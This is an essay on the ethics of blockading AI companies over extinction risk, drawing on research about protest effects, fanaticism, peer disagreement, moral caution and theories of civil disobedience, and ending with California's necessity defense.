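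A disruptive group might also help by making other groups look reasonable, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. News coverage seems to have a weaker version of this effect. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 German articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the disruptive group Last Generation increased, support for the more moderate Fridays for Future rose in articles and in comments on left-leaning sites, but fell in comments on right-leaning ones. These patterns disappeared over longer periods.

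Mayrhofer and colleagues also suggest why experiments and field studies disagree. Most experiments that found harm used invented groups, so they measured people's first reaction to strangers causing trouble. People who keep hearing about a real group may get used to it. If that is right, the first few blockades by a new AI protest group could do more damage than later ones.

Reviews of this literature are mostly favourable to disruption. Grist reports that Yale researchers reviewed 50 recent studies and found that protests tended to move coverage and opinion towards the climate cause without appearing to backfire. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) also describes research that found no backfire in any section of the population, but the fund pays for disruptive protests and so has an interest in the answer. Counting favourable studies can also mislead. A reader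 of another review, *Protest movements*, pointed out that a thousand studies of something useless would produce about fifty significant results by chance.

A protester could reasonably expect a blockade to attract attention for a week or two, make her group less popular and leave most people's opinion of the cause unchanged. That suggests r is small, and we can't be sure it is positive.

### Protests against AI

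Climate campaigners demand action on a problem most people already accept, whereas AI protesters often have to explain the problem first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports a preregistered trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 on a scale where environmental harms scored 100.

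Trippenbach and colleagues had already argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that people don't react well to hearing about existential risk, and that there is little strong evidence that prominent warnings have increased public interest in regulation. The founder's essay adds that PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. That comparison is unfair, since signing takes much less effort than travelling to a march, but the trial suggests that a protester can change r by changing the message on her banner.

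Other evidence is more encouraging for her. According to the same essay, Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments with 10,800 people that reading about existential risk raises concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. *Go Mobilize*, which compares AI protests with the campaign against genetically modified crops, finds that small AI protests have received a lot of coverage for their size. It describes a lack of political allies as their main handicap. This handicap may be smaller now, because the campaign group ControlAI has persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

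ControlAI did this with a team of three people and no blockade, which points to a gap in the formula. The formula compares an act with doing nothing, but a protester could usually spend the same day on something else. If writing to legislators would save five lives in expectation, and a blockade would save five and a half but do more harm, the blockade can meet its threshold and still be the wrong choice.

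The formula also treats p and r as separate, although a protester's reasons for a high p can affect her r. If she thinks extinction is almost certain because nobody can stop AI development, her r is close to zero and she has little reason to protest. Someone who thinks a ban would work but is unlikely to happen has more reason to protest.

People who disagree about the risk of extinction can disagree less about the value of a protest, as Cappelen and colleagues' four safeguards (a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight) illustrate. Suppose a protest raises the chance of a ban by the same tiny amount, whoever is right about the overall risk. The ban only saves us if the other three safeguards would have failed. If all four are equally reliable, the chance that the other three all fail is about 92% for a protester who puts the risk of extinction at 90%, and about 11% for an expert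 who puts it at 5%. Their estimates of the protest's value would then differ by a factor of about 9, while their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 18.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

At 90% credence, an act that removes a billionth of the risk saves 7.2 lives in expectation, so the formula would favour it even if it were certain to kill seven bystanders. The result gets worse if L includes people who haven't been born. If we count 10 quadrillion future lives, someone with 5% credence should expect an act that removes a trillionth of the risk to save 500 lives. By this reasoning, almost any harm seems acceptable if it has a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

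Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Roughly, a fanatic thinks that however good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of something sufficiently better is worth more. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts this view because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments starts with trades that look attractive. You would probably give up a certainty of saving one life for a 50% chance of saving ten, and that for a 25% chance of saving a hundred. If you keep halving the probability and multiplying the lives by ten, after thirty steps you have about a one in a billion chance of saving 10^30 lives. If every step was an improvement, this last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain. To avoid that conclusion, you have to refuse one of the trades.

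You could ignore any probability below some cut-off, but then a tiny difference in probability can decide whether an enormous loss counts at all. And if a million protesters each remove a billionth of the risk, together they remove a thousandth of it, yet under a cut-off each of them might have to treat her own contribution as nothing.

Another response is to say that total value has an upper limit, so each extra life adds less as the total approaches it. But then the value of saving future people can depend on how many good lives there have already been. Wilkinson objects that such a view can make our choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

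According to an online *Summary* of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney takes the middle position that a person's preferences can be incomplete, so that she ranks neither the safe option nor the gamble above the other. She could then reasonably decline a gamble on a tiny probability without claiming that it is worse.

An AI protester may be relying on a tiny probability even if the risk of extinction, p, is a substantial 5%, because the chance that her own act makes the difference is p × r, which can be minute. The fanaticism objection therefore applies much more to individual protests than to government policy, since a government could remove a large share of the risk.

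A better practical reply is that a huge L makes backfiring worse to the same extent. If the protester has no idea whether her act helps or harms, r averages out at about zero, and multiplying zero by 10 quadrillion lives still gives zero. The philosophical problem remains, because even slight evidence that an act helps would make its expected benefit enormous again. But she can't justify a harmful act just by pointing out how much is at stake. Most people would also say that the seven bystanders have a right not to be killed, whatever the formula gives.

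### Whether high stakes call for better evidence

The stakes may also affect what a protester is entitled to believe. Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, defend the view that whether you know something can depend on how much being right matters to you. They discuss two cases from Keith DeRose. In the first, Keith wants to pay in a cheque on a Friday but sees a long queue. He was at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he says he knows it will be open tomorrow and drives home. In the second, he has the same evidence, but an important payment will bounce if the money isn't in his account by Monday. He now says he doesn't know and had better go in and check.

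They argue that if Keith knew the bank would be open tomorrow, he would also know that waiting until then was his best option, and he should wait. But with so much at stake, he shouldn't wait. So he doesn't know, even though he has the same evidence as in the first case. DeRose himself thinks the stakes only change what Keith means by "know".

Jason Stanley goes further than Fantl and McGrath. He thinks your evidence consists of what you know, so raising the stakes can also take away some of your evidence. Fantl and McGrath reply that offering someone a large bet on a die doesn't change the probability of a six. If they are right, the stakes of a blockade don't lower a protester's 90% credence. They may only stop her from treating extinction as a settled fact.

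A critic could use this against her. A blockade can harm other people and her own cause, so she needs stronger evidence before relying on the belief that AI will kill everyone. But an AI company that relies on the belief that its product won't kill everyone risks far more if it is wrong, so it needs much stronger evidence than she does. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) gives an example that fits the company well, in which you may be justified in believing that a sandwich is nut-free until you learn that a guest has a peanut allergy.

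Caution is also harder here than in the bank and sandwich cases, where Keith can join the queue and the host can serve something else. A protester who stays at home is relying on the belief that the danger is small or that someone else will deal with it, and she could be wrong about that too. High stakes are therefore a reason for her to use her actual credence, without rounding it up to certainty or down to zero, but not a reason to wait. For example, an act that does harm worth 7.5 lives and removes a billionth of the risk has a threshold of about 94%. A protester whose credence is 90% would not go ahead if she used that figure, but would if she rounded it up to certainty.

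A protester who blocks a door also relies on believing that this will help. On the present evidence she doesn't know that it will, and the more likely she thinks extinction is, the worse a mistake would be. She can't settle her doubt as easily as Keith, who could walk into the bank. But she could show a few hundred people a mock news report of the blockade, as Vandeweerdt did with real reports, and see whether they become more or less willing to support her demand.

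## Whether the duty to defer weakens when the question is what to do

A protester could study blockades for years without settling whether they help, but on any given day she either joins one or doesn't. This difference between believing and acting might change how much weight she should give to the views of people who disagree with her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between belief and action with Laksha, a doctor who has to choose between surgery and medication for a patient. Her colleagues lean different ways, but all of them think it's a close call. She should suspend judgement about which treatment is best, but the patient stays ill while she does. If she spends days thinking it over, she has in effect chosen not to operate. You can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement on it, but the philosopher Richard Feldman points out that you can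 only do an act or not do it, and someone who suspends judgement about doing it ends up not doing it.

Having to act doesn't by itself remove the duty to defer. Laksha may choose surgery because her colleagues consider either treatment reasonable, so she isn't overriding anyone. A protester who goes ahead with a blockade is overriding her critics, who think it would be a mistake. Having to choose also gives her no reason to go back to her original credence. If hearing from experts has lowered her extinction estimate from 90% to 30%, she can decide what to do just as easily using the lower estimate.

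### Acting on a view you don't fully believe

A better argument for a weaker duty starts from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. To believe something is to feel that it is so, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in your reasoning or as a basis for action. Elgin's *Persistent disagreement* gives the example of a woman who was frightened by a frog as a small child and still feels that frogs are dangerous. She accepts that they aren't, so she lets her toddler wade in a frog pond.

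Elgin thinks the debate about disagreement should be about acceptance, because we can't choose our beliefs. She compares asking whether she should suspend a belief to asking whether she should be less than six feet tall. A protester who has listened to every objection may still be unable to stop feeling that AI will kill everyone, but she can decide whether to act on that feeling. *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, an article about what we owe our friends, gives a similar account, in which accepting something involves suppressing a belief's usual influence on reasoning and action, much as people regulate their emotions.

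So far, acceptance could justify restraint as easily as protest. But Elgin also gives a reason for sometimes accepting what your peers deny. Suppose two palaeontologists disagree about whether the Neanderthals died out without descendants. Palaeontologists also disagree about the Neanderthals' tools, communities and resistance to disease. If they gave up every premise that some peer disputes, they would have little left to reason with. Elgin follows the philosopher Philip Kitcher in thinking that when the evidence is unclear, a field may learn more if its members develop rival theories.

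In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher calls this kind of commitment "endorsement". In his example, Ellie studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think its colours warn predators that it is toxic. Ellie also thinks this is more likely, but she pursues the theory that the moths use their colours to signal to each other, because few people are working on it. She defends it in papers and plans her research around it, though she admits outside work that she doesn't believe it. Fleisher considers this rational because it helps the field find the truth.

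Stubborn researchers can also help science. In *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin mention the chemist Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, despite strong evidence against it. They also cite computer models in which researchers who resist the evidence keep their community from settling too early on a false theory.

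A protester whose credence has fallen to 9% could therefore keep working on the theory that AI will cause extinction. She could write papers about it, look for its weakest step and defend it in debates. If nobody did this, researchers might miss a real danger.

But a licence to pursue a theory doesn't extend to joining a blockade. Fleisher limits endorsement to a field of research, and thinks that outside it laypeople and policymakers should usually defer to experts. If a farmer asked Ellie whether netting painted like the moth would keep birds off his fruit, she should answer using the theory she thinks more likely. Elgin's case for tolerating disagreement is similarly limited. It concerns what to accept for the purposes of inquiry, and it requires both sides to know enough about the subject for their opinions to be worth taking seriously. A blockade is not an inquiry into whether AI is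 dangerous, and nothing that happened there would be evidence either way.

The protester could reply that her blockade tests a theory about protest. This reply has some merit, because we know little about how people react to blockades of AI companies. But she would be experimenting on employees who haven't agreed to take part, and she could first learn a good deal from people's reactions to mock news reports.

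Acting on one side of a dispute can seriously harm people outside it. Cocchiaro and Trpin discuss two epidemiologists, Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who advised the British government. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the two disagreed about how deadly the virus was and how much lockdowns and similar measures would change the number of deaths in the long run. Cocchiaro and Trpin think that science may have gained from their persistence, because two countries tried different strategies. But they also cite research that found stricter measures would have significantly reduced the harm to people in Sweden.

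AI companies should observe the same limit. A company's researchers may commit themselves to the theory that their safety methods will work, and test it as hard as they can. This doesn't entitle the company to rely on the theory when it releases a system that could kill people.

### "We should block the gate" as a claim

If two organisers disagree about whether to block a gate, we can also describe them as disagreeing about whether the claim "We should block the gate" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this translation to treat all disagreements as disagreements about belief. If the organisers have equally good judgement about protests, the argument from the restaurant bill seems to apply to them, and each should become less confident.

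People who disagree about what to do have to be careful about which claim they are discussing. "We should block the gate", "I should block the gate" and "Blocking the gate is the best thing for us to do" mean different things. An organiser might think that the group should block the gate but that a member with a sick child should stay at home.

Some philosophers think moral claims are exempt from conciliation. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, reviews their arguments. One is that if you had to adopt other people's moral opinions, you would no longer understand why right acts are right. Cosker-Rowland replies that conciliation only requires you to become less sure of your own opinion, which may be the first step towards understanding the question better.

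Another argument comes from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. He imagines us meeting a community of people who are as intelligent as we are and agree with us about every non-moral fact, but think we should brutally kill innocent people for the pleasure of the many. Surely meeting them shouldn't make us less confident that this is wrong. Cosker-Rowland agrees, but points out that we have no reason to consider these people our peers about morality. Someone can be right about physics and chemistry without being good at judging right and wrong.

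The same reply limits how far a protester has to defer to AI researchers. A researcher may know more than she does about neural networks without being even her peer on whether sit-ins are permissible. But she can't treat everyone who objects to sit-ins as a moral monster. She probably agrees with most of them about murder, cruelty and slavery, and Cosker-Rowland thinks such broad agreement is a good reason to count people as peers on the moral questions they still disagree about.

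A moral superior is harder to identify than a superior weather forecaster, because we can check a forecaster's past predictions but have no similar test of who has been right about ethics. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference seems suspicious because deferring to a mere peer seems suspicious. If that is right, a protester has little reason to let somebody else decide whether a blockade is wrong, but she still has good reason to doubt her own opinion if many thoughtful people reject it.

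So the duty to conciliate seems about the same for "We should block the gate" as for "AI will cause extinction". But in practice it favours the person who opposes acting. Cosker-Rowland's version of conciliationism requires you to suspend judgement when your peers are split roughly evenly, between 40/60 and 60/40. If both organisers suspend judgement about whether to block the gate, nobody blocks it, which is what the organiser who opposed the blockade wanted.

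### When doubt is a reason not to act

This lopsidedness may be a good thing. In an example from Cosker-Rowland, Penny, a police officer, is about to fire at a target on a shooting range, but she has no good reason to rule out that a cleaner is moving around behind it. It would be wrong for her to shoot, even if nobody is there. On one view, it is likewise wrong to do anything you aren't justified in believing is permissible. A protester whose peers were evenly split on whether a blockade is permissible would then have to stay away from it.

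Enoch (2014) makes a more general case for caution in *A defense of moral deference*. He argues that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes requires us to defer to somebody with better moral judgement. Suppose a protester has taken part in ten actions she thought were justified and now regrets six. A friend had warned her against those six and no others. If the friend objects to the eleventh, it would be reckless to go ahead just because her own reasoning seems convincing again. The people she might wrong wouldn't be any better off because she had thought it through for herself.

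Enoch accepts that there is something odd about leaving moral questions to other people. His explanation, in *Moral Deference*, is roughly that we want people to respond emotionally to whatever makes an act wrong, such as someone's pain, and not just to the fact that it is wrong. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2019) also allows that working out a moral truth for yourself may be better, but suggests that the risk of acting wrongly could almost always outweigh this benefit.

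The principle of moral caution, which Matheson (2021), in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, defends, doesn't require anyone to identify a moral expert. According to this principle, you shouldn't do something you have thought about if two conditions hold:

1. You should believe that it is seriously wrong, or suspend judgement about whether it is.
2. You know that it isn't wrong to refrain from doing it.

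Matheson imagines that Vlad is operating a car crusher when his friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the next car. Another friend, Marco, is quite sure that she hasn't. It would be wrong for Vlad to crush the car without finding out, even if it turned out to be empty.

Matheson applies the principle of moral caution to eating meat. *Peer Disagreement*, a course handout, quotes a survey in which 48% of philosophers consider eating animals permissible and 45% don't. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to eat something else. If we should therefore suspend judgement about whether eating meat is seriously wrong, moral caution requires us to avoid it in most situations. A blockade looks similar, since thoughtful people disagree about whether it is wrong and few think it is wrong to stay away.

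However, the principle of moral caution covers only acts that might be seriously wrong. Many people who object to a sit-in would say that keeping employees out of their office for two hours is wrong, but not seriously wrong. The principle is therefore a much stronger argument against sabotage, or anything else that could injure people, than against a short, peaceful sit-in.

Whether someone may act also depends on what they know. In a variation on Matheson's example, Uri knows that the car is empty, so he may crush it, although Vlad may not. Similarly, an action might be justified for an engineer who has seen for herself that a company is hiding a dangerous test result, but not for an outsider who has only heard a rumour.

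A serious objection is that moral caution would have held back moral progress. Matheson considers a society whose best moral thinkers are divided about whether interracial marriage is seriously wrong. Staying single is clearly permissible, so the principle implies that an interracial couple in that society would do wrong by marrying. One could accept this result and blame it on the society's poor moral thinking, or restrict the principle to cases where refraining involves no significant moral loss. Giving up a marriage is such a loss, so the couple may marry. A protester could say that staying at home also involves a significant loss if it means giving up a real chance to reduce the risk of extinction. But she would need evidence that her blockade offers such a chance.

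Matheson also thinks the principle doesn't apply if you have a well-supported explanation of why the majority is mistaken. A protester might point out that many AI researchers depend on the industry for their income. This may explain why some of them think blockades are wrong, but plenty of people with no stake in AI think so too.

*In Praise of Passivity* (2012), by the philosopher Michael Huemer, recommends even more restraint. Huemer compares today's voters, activists and politicians to medieval doctors, who understood the body so poorly that their treatments often did more harm than good. He thinks society is also very hard to understand, and that people who don't know how to solve a social problem often do best to leave it alone. A protester who doesn't know whether blockades help or backfire can't easily dismiss this argument.

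### Whether staying at home is safe

All these arguments for caution work only if doing nothing is safe. Vlad harms nobody if he waits. But if AI companies are running a one in ten risk of killing everyone, it may be wrong to do nothing when you could help to stop them. Huemer's medical comparison also applies to the companies, since they are changing society in ways that nobody fully understands. For them, the passive choice would be not to build the next system.

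Matheson's discussion of charity strengthens this reply. People disagree about whether it is seriously wrong not to give more to charity, but hardly anyone thinks it would be wrong to give more, at least until the giving becomes a real sacrifice. Matheson concludes that moral caution requires most of us to give more than we do. Similarly, thoughtful people might disagree about whether it is seriously wrong to do nothing about AI, but almost nobody thinks it is wrong to write to a legislator or join a lawful march. Moral caution would then require the protester to act, but lawfully.

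If she had no lawful way to help, people would dispute every option she had, and the principle would no longer tell her what to do. She would have to compare the risks. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the blockade is wrong and a 10% chance that doing nothing is wrong. If she only wanted to minimise the chance of acting wrongly, she would do nothing. But suppose that doing nothing, if it is wrong, is five times as bad as wrongly delaying some employees:

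Blockade: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Doing nothing: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The blockade is now slightly less risky. Enoch's duty to minimise risk applies only when other things are equal, and here they aren't. But if she can write to legislators instead, and thinks there is only a 2% chance that doing only that is the more serious wrong, the figure for writing is 0.02 × 5, or 0.1, which is lower than for either of the other options.

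A protester should therefore give other people's objections more weight than usual when her act could seriously wrong someone and she has an undisputed alternative that would do nearly as much good. If she has no such alternative, their objections still count, but she can't assume that staying at home is safer.

### Four questions in one decision

A decision to blockade a company depends on at least four questions, and different people are well placed to answer them.

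| Question | Who may know better than the protester | How far she should defer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction? | AI researchers, safety researchers and forecasters | A lot on technical points, less on the overall estimate |
| How much harm would be worth accepting to reduce the risk? | Nobody in general, though the people blocked know what it costs them | Little, but she should listen |
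| Would a blockade help? | Social scientists, experienced organisers and legislators | A lot where they have evidence, which is thin |
| Is a blockade permissible? | Perhaps people who have studied the arguments closely | Little on the conclusion, but their disagreement should lower her confidence |

When an AI researcher says that the risk of extinction is 5% and that protesters should therefore stop protesting, her training supports the estimate but not the advice. Another researcher could accept the same 5% and think it justifies emergency measures. They would disagree about how much risk is acceptable in exchange for the benefits of AI, and a doctorate in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to settle that.

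The protester may gain most from deferring to others about whether a blockade would help. People can observe what happened to public opinion after past protests, so experience and research should make their judgements more accurate. Judgements about human extinction are harder to improve, because nobody can observe it and then learn from it. A legislator's assistant may know little about AI and still be the best person to ask whether a blockade would persuade the legislator.

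Philosophers disagree about whether they count as experts on moral questions. Ben Cross argues that they don't, because they disagree so much about the issues that come before ethics committees. Cosker-Rowland suggests that they may, because if disagreement undermines most people's opinions on a moral issue, the only people with justified opinions may be those who know all the arguments and have found answers to them that their opponents consider reasonable. Few protesters have met that standard on the ethics of lawbreaking, and most of their critics haven't either.

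A protester can also split up the decision to see where her doubts should lie. Suppose she is 95% sure that the risk is high enough to justify some disruption, 80% sure that a two-hour delay is an acceptable burden, 55% sure that a blockade would help and 60% sure that it is permissible. If the answers are independent, she should be only about 25% sure that all four are yes (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). Many arguments between protesters and their critics are about the risk, but becoming certain about it would make the least difference here, raising the total to just 26%. Becoming 90% sure that blockades help would raise it to 41%.

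### Which credence should guide her

Gregory Lewis distinguishes two estimates, a person's own impression of the arguments and her all-things-considered credence. A protester who keeps both can defer on these questions without hiding her own opinion. She can write down her impression before she asks anyone else, ask others for their impressions, and only then combine them.

An organiser deciding whether to do something that affects other people should use her all-things-considered credence. Suppose her own impression is that a blockade has an 80% chance of making the television news, while three equally experienced organisers each say 20%. The average of the four is 35%. If she were offered an even bet that the blockade would make the news, she should turn it down, however strongly she felt that it would. It would be strange for her to use 35% when her own money is at stake and 80% when she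 is deciding whether to delay 300 employees.

Her impression is still useful for deciding what to study. If the argument for extinction looks 90% convincing to her and she can't find the flaw that others see in it, she has good reason to spend more time on it, even if her all-things-considered credence is 15%. She should also report her impression in discussions, as long as she makes clear that it is an impression. A colleague who hears Ellie defend the signalling theory at a conference understands that researchers argue for theories they don't fully believe, but somebody who reads "AI will kill us all" on a banner will assume that the person holding it thinks so, all things considered.

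One worry about deferring is that nobody would take risks for a cause because of a 15% credence reached by carefully pooling their opinion with other people's. People who resisted a mistaken majority often had to trust their own impressions, but so did people who resisted a majority that was right, and their impressions felt just as convincing. A 15% credence is also high enough to justify many kinds of protest, so a protester may not need a higher one.

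### Agreeing on an act for different reasons

People don't have to settle their disagreement about probabilities if they would choose the same act. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A protester who puts the chance of extinction at 90% is far more pessimistic than Amodei, who gave a 25% chance of things going very badly. But if a 25% chance is enough to justify slowing down, a 90% chance normally is too, so they can work for the same policy without either deferring to the other.

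The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin warned that agreement about what to do can be spurious. People sometimes favour the same act only because they disagree about both the facts and the values, and the two disagreements cancel out. Suppose one organiser wants a blockade to attract publicity. She values it at +10 if it makes the news and −5 if it doesn't. Another thinks that publicity would hurt the cause and only wants to delay the company's work quietly, so she values it at −10 if it makes the news and +5 if it doesn't. If c is the chance that it makes the news, the blockade's expected value is:

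For the first organiser: 10c − 5(1 − c) = 15c − 5

For the second organiser: −10c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 15c

The organiser who wants publicity thinks the chance of getting it, c, is 80%, which gives her an expected value of 7. The one who wants to avoid publicity thinks c is 10%, which gives her 3.5. Both vote for the blockade. But the first should support it only if c is above a third, and the second only if c is below a third, so they could not both be in favour if they agreed on c. Their unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence that the blockade is a good idea.

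This suggests testing an alliance by asking whether its members would still agree if they shared the same estimates. Amodei and the protester pass if both would support slowing down at 25% and at 90%. Two rival companies might fail if each backs a slowdown because it expects the rules to hurt the other more. When they find out whom the rules hurt more, at least one of them will stop supporting the slowdown.

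Even when people agree for compatible reasons, they have agreed only on the act they discussed. Amodei's essay proposes steps for companies and governments. Someone could support every one of them and still oppose a blockade because she thinks it would backfire or that it is wrong to keep people out of their workplace. A protester can cite Amodei as evidence that a worried insider wants the industry to slow down. To show support for blocking his company's door, the protester would have to find people who have considered such a blockade and approve of it.

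## Breaking the law on a belief that others reasonably reject

The employees inside a blockaded building haven't approved of the blockade either. Suppose one of them has read much the same arguments as the protester and puts the risk of extinction at 1%. The protester makes him lose a morning's work over a danger he has thought about and considers small. She can't just reply that any reasonable person would share her estimate, because many of the people she has to count as peers give figures closer to his.

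Whoever is right about AI, she owes it to him to keep the delay short, tell him who she is and why she is there, leave a way out in case of fire, and stay to face the police. She should also ask whether she would accept the same treatment from someone whose estimate she rejects. Some people believe that slowing AI down will cause millions of deaths by delaying new medicines. If one of them chained the door of a group that campaigns for a pause, she would expect a better reason than his certainty.

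### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), pointed out that people use "wrong" in several senses, depending on what they judge the act against. "Permissible" varies in the same way:

- Fact-relative: the act would be permissible if we knew all the relevant facts.
- Evidence-relative: it would be permissible if the things the available evidence supports were true.
- Belief-relative: it would be permissible if the agent's own beliefs were true.

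Suppose a guest at a party knocks a glass out of a stranger's hand because she thinks the drink is poisoned. If she saw someone tip in powder from a box marked "rat poison", but the box held sugar, only the evidence justified her. If she acted on a hunch and the drink really was poisoned, only the facts justified her. If she acted on a hunch and the drink was harmless, she can offer only her own belief in her defense. We might not think badly of her, but the stranger can fairly complain, and she should at least replace his drink.

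A protester who sincerely believes there is a 90% chance that AI will cause extinction will usually pass the belief-relative test, provided she also believes that the blockade will help and that nothing gentler would work as well. But this test is too easy to pass, as some of the people who set fire to phone masts in Britain in 2020 no doubt sincerely believed that 5G signals spread Covid-19. Sincerity affects how much we should blame someone, but it does little to justify the act to the people it harms.

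The fact-relative test depends on whether the blockade will help to prevent extinction, not on her estimate. A single blockade almost certainly won't help, even if extinction is coming. This doesn't show that she should stay at home, since it is sensible to install a smoke alarm even though most never detect a fire. Nobody knows the relevant facts about AI in advance, so this test can't guide a decision.

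An evidence-relative justification is the kind the employee can most reasonably demand, since he and the protester can both examine the evidence. When the danger is uncertain, the evidence supports a credence instead of a plain belief, and other people's opinions are part of that evidence. The protester's estimate of 90% will probably fail this standard, but the blockade might still be permissible. If the evidence supports only 10%, and a 10% risk is enough to justify a short delay that really would help, she is acting permissibly for a partly mistaken reason. She would therefore do better to defend the blockade with a figure that the employee might accept.

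### A right that doesn't depend on being correct

The arguments so far treat disagreement as a difficulty for the protester. David Lefkowitz, in his 2007 article *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience*, uses it to defend her. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens of a legitimate democracy reasonably disagree about what justice requires, but they need common rules, so they have a duty to respect what the majority decides.
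2. Every public debate has to end before everyone has had a full hearing. A minority may lose because it ran out of time or money, even though its case was good.
3. The right to take part in politics therefore includes a right to go on contesting a decision after losing, if necessary by breaking the law publicly and within limits.

On this view, people may obey the law or disobey it in this restrained way. They have this right even if they are wrong about the issue, just as a newspaper has a right to publish a mistaken opinion. The right protects them from some kinds of interference, but other people can still tell them that they are making a mistake.

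Stop AI looks like the kind of minority Lefkowitz has in mind. About 20 members attended its press conference on the morning of its first San Francisco trial, and according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), no other news outlet that had received the emailed press release came. But Lefkowitz's argument fits AI companies imperfectly, because it is about decisions that a majority has made, and nobody voted for OpenAI to build AGI. The protester can answer that she is contesting the government's failure to forbid it, but the employee could still ask why he should suffer for her dispute with the government.

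Joseph Raz had earlier denied that people have such a right in a liberal state. He argued that the law there already protects their right to take part in politics, so they don't need a right to break it. On his view, disobedience could still be justified in a particular case, but only by the merits of the cause, so the protester would have to show that the danger is serious and that her act would help. Lefkowitz's view allows her to be wrong about both and still be within her rights, as long as she keeps to the limits he sets.

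The right Lefkowitz defends has a drawback for the protester, since her opponents have it too. It also covers only modest acts and doesn't exempt her from all legal consequences. Lefkowitz argues that the state may impose a penalty, such as a fine, to keep lawbreaking from becoming too easy a choice, but shouldn't punish her, because punishment also condemns what she did.

Kimberley Brownlee starts from personal conviction rather than democratic procedure. In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), she proposes four signs that a conviction is sincere and serious. People who hold such a conviction act consistently with it, judge others by the same standard, don't evade the consequences of holding it, and try to explain it to others. A protester against chatbots who uses one to write her press releases is not acting consistently with her conviction. Brownlee thinks that people who disobey openly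 often meet these conditions better than those who refuse secretly. She argues that a decent society shouldn't put too much pressure on people to act against their deepest convictions, so the law should sometimes excuse those who disobey it out of conviction.

This explains why a sincere protester deserves more sympathy than someone who blocks a door for fun. It doesn't determine how much the employee has to put up with, since he may have deep convictions too. A conviction can also meet all four conditions and still be badly mistaken.

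John Rawls is stricter. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he says civil disobedience should appeal to the majority's own sense of justice. He thinks it is normally justified only if the injustice is substantial and clear, ordinary political appeals have failed, and not so many groups with equally good claims are doing the same that respect for the law would break down. A law that denies some citizens the vote is clearly unjust to anyone who reads it, while the claim that AI will kill everyone is a disputed prediction.

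The protester could say that the clear injustice is exposing people to a serious risk of death without asking them. This argument is better than one that rests on her 90% credence in extinction, because someone whose credence is 5% can also accept it. She would still have to meet Rawls's condition that ordinary appeals have failed, and ControlAI's success with parliamentarians makes that hard to claim.

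### Persuading and coercing

Lefkowitz's argument allows a losing minority to keep making its case, but not obviously to get its way by coercing those it has failed to persuade. If a group forced an AI company to close simply by blocking its doors, it would have imposed its estimate of extinction risk on everyone else.

An English judge raised this objection against four climate activists. In *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), the judge found that they had planned massive disruption to gain media attention and "force the government to act", because they were dissatisfied with lawful democratic means. The judge grouped these two aims together, but they can be separated. Someone who uses force doesn't need to convince people, whereas someone who seeks attention wants them to listen and may fail to convince them.

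A door blockade is partly coercion and partly communication. It coerces employees for as long as it lasts, because they can't ignore a locked door the way they can ignore a leaflet. It doesn't seriously coerce the company, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars won't stop training models because some of its staff arrived late. To its managers, the blockade is mostly a message. This changes if the blockade goes on for weeks, or if the protesters block something the company can't do without, such as the power supply to a data centre.

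One can also ask whether the protesters would be satisfied if the company gave in only to get its doors back, and nobody had changed their mind about AI. Stop AI wants to shut OpenAI down and planned to return to its gate after each release, which suggests that some members would be. But Stop AI's blockades have been far too small to force the company to give in, and an act can be mainly persuasive in practice even if the people doing it would have liked to use more pressure.

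### The necessity defence in California

A court has to answer a narrower version of the same question. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard jury instruction, lists six requirements for a necessity defense, and the defendant has to prove that each is more likely than not true.

| What the defendant must prove | What this would mean for someone blockading an AI company |
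|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | The danger had to be close at hand |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Marching or lobbying would not have been enough |
| Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one avoided | The blockade was less dangerous than the AI |
| She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm | She sincerely thought that the blockade was needed |
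| A reasonable person would also have believed this | Someone sensible in her circumstances would have thought so too |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | She had not helped to create the danger |

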